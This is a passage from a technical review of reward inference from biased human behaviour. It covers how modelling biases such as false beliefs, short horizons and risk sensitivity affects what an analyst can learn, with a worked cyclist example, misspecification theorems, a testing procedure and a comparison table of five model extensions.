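The true answers are 66%, 73% and the road. Adding a reward for the yard makes the fit perfect, but the app then sends the cyclist through the yard every evening, which is half a point worse for them than the road. The effort-only model predicts badly in both settings but still leads to the right advice, because it can't represent a liking for yards.

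So a new parameter can improve the fit by moving an error into the one part of the model that somebody else will use.

A real improvement in fit can also leave the inferred reward almost unchanged, as it did when Kim and colleagues used state-dependent foresight. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, the fit improved but the inferred reward was useless.

### When a bias reveals a preference

One reason to model a bias is that a biased person's choices sometimes reveal a preference that a perfect planner's choices would not. Suppose there is no noise and the analyst knows that the yard's reward is either −1 or −0.6. A perfect planner values the yard at −2.5 or −2.1 and takes the road either way. A cyclist who thinks the gate is shut two evenings in five values it at −2.2 or −1.8, and so takes the road if the reward is −1 and the yard if it is −0.6. An analyst who knows about this belief can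 work out the reward from a single trip.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested how general this is. It simulated people with eight kinds of bias, each made by changing one part of Bellman's equation. Three concerned time: a low discount factor, a short horizon and hyperbolic discounting. Two distorted the transition probabilities. People with an illusion of control misjudged how random the world is, while optimists gave too much weight to good outcomes and pessimists to bad ones. Prospect bias compressed large gains and losses and made losses count for more than gains, and "extremal" people cared about the best moment of an episode instead of the total. The last bias was Boltzmann noise.

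The environments were 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which gives 64 possible reward functions. The analyst knew the exact bias, watched 3, 15 or 30 actions, and updated the probability of each reward function by Bayes' rule. The score was the log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function, so lower is better. An analyst who learns nothing and treats all 64 as equally likely scores log 64, or 4.16.

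Every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting at which the analyst learned more than from a perfect planner. With each bias at its best setting, moderate optimism gave the best result after 30 actions, followed by an illusion of control and then Boltzmann noise. Many other settings made inference worse, particularly the extreme ones. For example, someone who thinks the gate is almost never shut takes the yard at either reward, so the analyst learns nothing about the reward from that choice.

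The comparison also slightly overstates the benefit of bias, because the perfect planner never makes random errors. Chan and colleagues prove that noise alone can make behaviour far more informative. With one state and two actions, a perfect planner's choices show only which action is better, whereas softmax frequencies also show by how much. But the proof assumes that the analyst knows the exact frequencies, and the demonstrator in the standard model already chooses by softmax. Optimism and an illusion of control are also more informative than Boltzmann noise, and this finding is more relevant to extensions of the standard model.

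They found the same pattern in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge into traffic and its driver had one of four reward functions. The table shows what the analyst learned from drivers who planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. Information is the improvement in log loss over a uniform guess among the four reward functions, with a maximum of log 4, or 1.39. The other columns come from a second algorithm, which estimates a single set of reward weights. Similarity is 1 if these weights have the same proportions as the true ones, and the return is what a car earns by planning with them.

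| Driver's horizon | Information gained | Similarity to true weights | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The drivers with the longest horizon merged between the same two cars whatever they wanted. Those with shorter horizons left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise, so their choice gave roughly one yes-or-no answer about their preferences, which is log 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. In the columns on the right, the best driver to learn from depends on the measure used. The weights inferred from the five-step driver were less accurate, but planning with them earned more. Even the very poor weights from the seven-step driver earned 86% of the normalised return, so a high return is weak evidence that the inferred reward is right.

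### When the analyst models the wrong bias

All these gains require the analyst to know the bias. When Chan and colleagues treated every biased person as Boltzmann-rational, the inferred rewards were often worse than no inference, because the analyst became confident in the wrong reward. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because they can't see the larger one further away. An analyst who assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the two rewards are worth about the same.

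An approximate model was often good enough. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength usually worked better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. So did mistaking a short planning window for a low discount factor, or the reverse.

If the cyclist believes the odds are one in eight and the analyst assumes a belief of one in four, the error in the yard's reward falls to 0.34 points, from 1.01 when the analyst ignores the bias. But if the cyclist knows the true odds and the analyst assumes a belief of one in eight, the yard's reward comes out at −2.01 instead of −1, which is as large an error as ignoring the bias caused in the first case.

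*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites four earlier works for the claim that modelling uncertainty or suboptimality can improve reward inference. The evidence is narrower than that list suggests, because in one of the four, Laidlaw and Dragan's work on habits, the reward was known throughout and didn't have to be inferred. The 2026 paper also points out that all four assume behaviour that doesn't change over time, so they don't cover people who are still learning.

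### How much can a small error matter?

No model of human bias will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward deteriorates as the model gets worse. The theorems in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* are discouraging. They use a distance between rewards that runs from 0, if the two rank all policies identically, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. This distance ignores potential shaping and the size of the rewards. If the analyst's transition probabilities differ at all from the demonstrator's, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed. The same holds for the discount factor in any environment where actions affect what happens next. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards, once shaping has been removed.

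As with potential shaping, this happens because reward terms that cancel under one set of odds may not cancel under another. Suppose one cyclist gets 1,000 points for finding the gate shut and loses an extra 500 for entering the yard, and for a second cyclist both signs are reversed. If the gate is shut half the time, these terms cancel and the two behave identically, so the analyst has to infer the same reward for both. If the analyst wrongly puts the chance at 51% and the app plans with that figure, the yard should be worth 10 points more to the first cyclist and 10 less to the second, so the inferred reward is badly wrong for at least one of them.

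The theorem is so strong because it allows every possible reward function, including those with enormous terms that happen to cancel. Skalse and Abate's warning about very mild misspecification rests on this theorem, which is also a good argument for restricting the reward. But it doesn't show that a one-point error in the odds usually ruins the result.

Another of these theorems shows that an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred reward. This happens when people are nearly indifferent. Someone who takes the yard on 50.1% of evenings slightly prefers it, and someone who takes it on 49.9% slightly prefers the road. These preferences are opposites on a scale that ignores size, but each amounts to only 0.004 points. The paper suggests ruling out rewards this close to indifference.

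The Boltzmann-rational model is enough for an analyst who only needs the best plan, provided the demonstrator gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest probability. The distribution of mistakes doesn't otherwise matter, so the model still works for a person who slips equally often on easy and hard choices. It has trouble when a false belief makes the person take the worse route more often.

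### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how the error in the inferred reward grows with the error in the human model. They assume that behaviour determines the reward uniquely, which removes the ambiguity that the previous theorems rely on. They measure the error in the human model by relative entropy (KL), averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits.

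Hong and colleagues' negative result covers tasks with continuous actions. For any data set, they construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, yet the squared error in the reward parameters is still more than half the largest possible. They do this by changing the demonstrator's probabilities only at the exact actions that appear in the data. They consider this construction too contrived to worry about in practice.

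Their positive result is a bound:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL(true behaviour ‖ assumed model)

The constant c measures how sharply the log probabilities of actions curve as the reward parameters change. If behaviour responds strongly to the reward, c is large and the bound is tight. If some change in the reward does not affect behaviour, c is zero and the bound gives no information. The result is therefore consistent with the theorems about gates and 1,000-point bonuses, which rely on such changes.

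A proportionate error can still be large. For the cyclist who believes in odds of one in eight, the KL divergence at the junction is 0.122, and c is 0.22 between the true and fitted rewards, so the squared error is at most 1.09. The actual squared error is 1.02, since the standard model assigns the yard a reward of about zero when the true reward is −1. The error is this large because the cyclist's belief is quite wrong, not because the example is contrived.

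Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for two biases. With A actions, rewards between −R and R, and internal dynamics that differ from the assumed ones by at most Δ (the sum of the absolute differences in probability), it is at most

2AR Δ / (1 − γ)²

With four actions and R = 1, moving one percentage point of probability from one next state to another gives a bound of 16 at γ = 0.9 and 1,600 at γ = 0.99. At a divergence of 16, the model would typically give people's actions a probability millions of times too low, so the bound is too loose to be much use in any particular case. The bound for a wrong discount factor has a similar form, with (1 − γ) for the assumed factor times (1 − γ) for the true one in the denominator.

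The experiments give a better idea of how large the error in the inferred reward is. In three small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, or discounted future rewards too steeply. In Lunar Lander, they misjudged the engine's power or were still learning the game. In every case, the error grew smoothly with the divergence between the assumed model and the true one. Hong and colleagues then collected landings from ten people and trained a network to imitate them. As they moved the assumed model from a near-optimal pilot towards this network, the inferred reward improved steadily.

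These tests were easier than real problems in two ways. The unknown reward was always a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, which left little room for one error to mask another. The better models of the human pilots were also mixtures that included the network they were supposed to explain, so they were bound to be closer to it. An analyst working from a theory of someone's bias has no guarantee that the theory will make the model more accurate.

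### A procedure for testing a bias

The results point to a way of working, which the 100 evenings can illustrate.

The analyst should restrict the reward before fitting any model, so that the choice isn't influenced by which restriction gives the more attractive answer. In the example, the analyst assumes that reward depends only on effort. This assumption needs its own justification because it is the main reason the bias can be identified.

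The next step is to free one behavioural parameter at a time. The effort-only model has a log-likelihood of −88.0, which rises to −83.4 with a believed chance of 12%, a discount factor of 0.24, or a taste for risk with α = −2.2. Freeing all three together would hide that each alone is enough to produce this improvement.

The analyst next plots the profile likelihood, which is the best achievable likelihood at each value of the new parameter. For each possible belief about the gate, the analyst refits the effort weight and records the highest log-likelihood. The curve peaks at 12% and has fallen by 1.92, the usual cut-off for a 95% interval, at 28%. Between 0 and 12% it never drops that far below the peak, so the interval runs from 0 to 28%. The true odds of 50% are well outside it. If the analyst also fits the yard's reward, the curve becomes perfectly flat from 0 to 100%. An optimiser would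 still return a single belief, and only the plot shows that every other belief fits equally well.

A flat curve shows that the data can't determine the parameter. Estimates may still be poor when the curve isn't flat, so the analyst should simulate new data from the fitted model, fit the model again, and check whether the new estimates match the original parameters. With 100 simulated evenings, the estimated belief is typically off by about 12 percentage points, and roughly one fit in seven gives a belief of zero. With 1,000 evenings, the typical error is about 4 points.

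Recovering the parameters doesn't show that the model is right. If the analyst simulates a cyclist who likes risk and fits the belief model to the results, they will estimate a belief of about 12%, as confidently as if the belief model were right. Simulating from the rival models too is therefore worthwhile.

Only new environments can distinguish explanations that fit the existing data equally well. Suppose the owner locks the gate for a few weeks and puts up a notice. The impatient cyclist would still enter the yard on 59% of evenings, and one who likes the yard would enter on 34%. The misinformed cyclist and the one who likes risk would both drop to 16%. Telling the cyclist the normal odds would then distinguish the last two explanations. The analyst should write down the predictions before the test, since almost any model can explain the outcome afterwards.

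Economists have run tests of this kind. Rawat and Rust cite two field experiments, by Todd and Wolpin (2006) and Lee and colleagues (2026), in which a model fitted only to the control group accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour. This is much better evidence than accurate predictions on held-out episodes from the same setting, though it still tests the reward only indirectly.

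The last step is to report every reward that hasn't been ruled out and the decision each would lead to. If only effort matters, the app should pick the road whatever the cyclist believes. If the yard's reward is free, it could be anything from about −1.3 to 1.3, and the right route depends on its value. The road is better if the cyclist thinks the gate is shut on fewer than 31% of evenings, and the yard is better otherwise. So the analyst doesn't need a precise estimate of the belief, because asking the cyclist whether the gate is shut more or less than a third of the time would almost be enough to choose the route.

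### Why AIC and BIC can't choose

Analysts often compare models with a score that penalises extra parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is minus twice the log-likelihood plus 2 for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the 2 with the logarithm of the number of observations. A lower score is better on both criteria.

The 100 evenings contain 133 choices, so BIC adds 4.9 points for each parameter. The effort-only model has an AIC of 178.1 and a BIC of 181.0. The model with a reward for the yard and the model with a free belief both have an AIC of 170.9 and a BIC of 176.7. Both criteria correctly reject the effort-only model, but they can't distinguish between the other two, which lead the app to different decisions.

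The two models predict the same probability for every action, so their likelihoods stay equal however many evenings the analyst records. Cross-validation on choices from the same setting can't distinguish them either.

When two models fit equally well but have different numbers of parameters, AIC and BIC select the smaller one, which can be worse than a tie. With an unrestricted reward, the standard model already fits every action probability, so a bias parameter adds a penalty without improving the likelihood. AIC and BIC would therefore always select the model with no bias, even when the person is badly misinformed. The penalties are designed to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in the sample, so they don't rule out a reward that compensates for the bias, which would also predict future choices well.

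### The five extensions compared

Evidence about fit is easier to collect than evidence about rewards. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function. Asking people to state their rewards doesn't fully solve this, since their answers may be biased too. Most of the table's last column therefore comes from simulations. The figures for fit come from different tasks and measures, so they can't be compared with each other. Parameter counts are for the problem with 10 states and 4 actions, unless the table names a study.

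| Extension | Parameters added | Ambiguity created | Data needed | Best reported gain in fit | Evidence that the reward improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned beliefs | Up to 360, or 32 in the tennis study | Optimism looks like a high reward | Several tasks with known rewards, or a separate measure of beliefs | Tennis: better than an unrestricted description in 8 of 10 pairings, after a penalty for parameters | Simulated users: the standard model recovered the reward only after learning their beliefs |
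| Limited horizon | One, or a set of weights that varies by person or state | Short-sightedness looks like indifference to later outcomes | Payoffs at several delays, or several people with the same reward | Road-crossing game: 54.9% to 64.7% of held-out actions | Simulated drivers with a known horizon; in people, the reward changed little |
| Inconsistent discounting | One or two, plus an assumption about whether people foresee their lapses | Present bias looks like general impatience or a liking for the first step | Two changes that affect only future payoffs, over at least three periods | No comparable figure | Simulated people with a known bias |
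| Risk sensitivity | One, or a set of limits on the probabilities | Caution looks like pessimism or a dislike of the risky option | Gambles of different sizes, with the odds known to the person | Driving simulator: 10.6% lower error in following distance | In people, some reward weights changed a lot, with no true reward to check them against |
| Learned bias | A whole neural network | Any reward fits, including the reverse of the true one | Many tasks, some with known rewards | Simulated people: 69% of actions, against 24% for an exact optimal planner | Simulated people: plans earned 89.5% of the maximum with some rewards known, against 79.7% for a Boltzmann network, but 2.6% for the version that predicted best |
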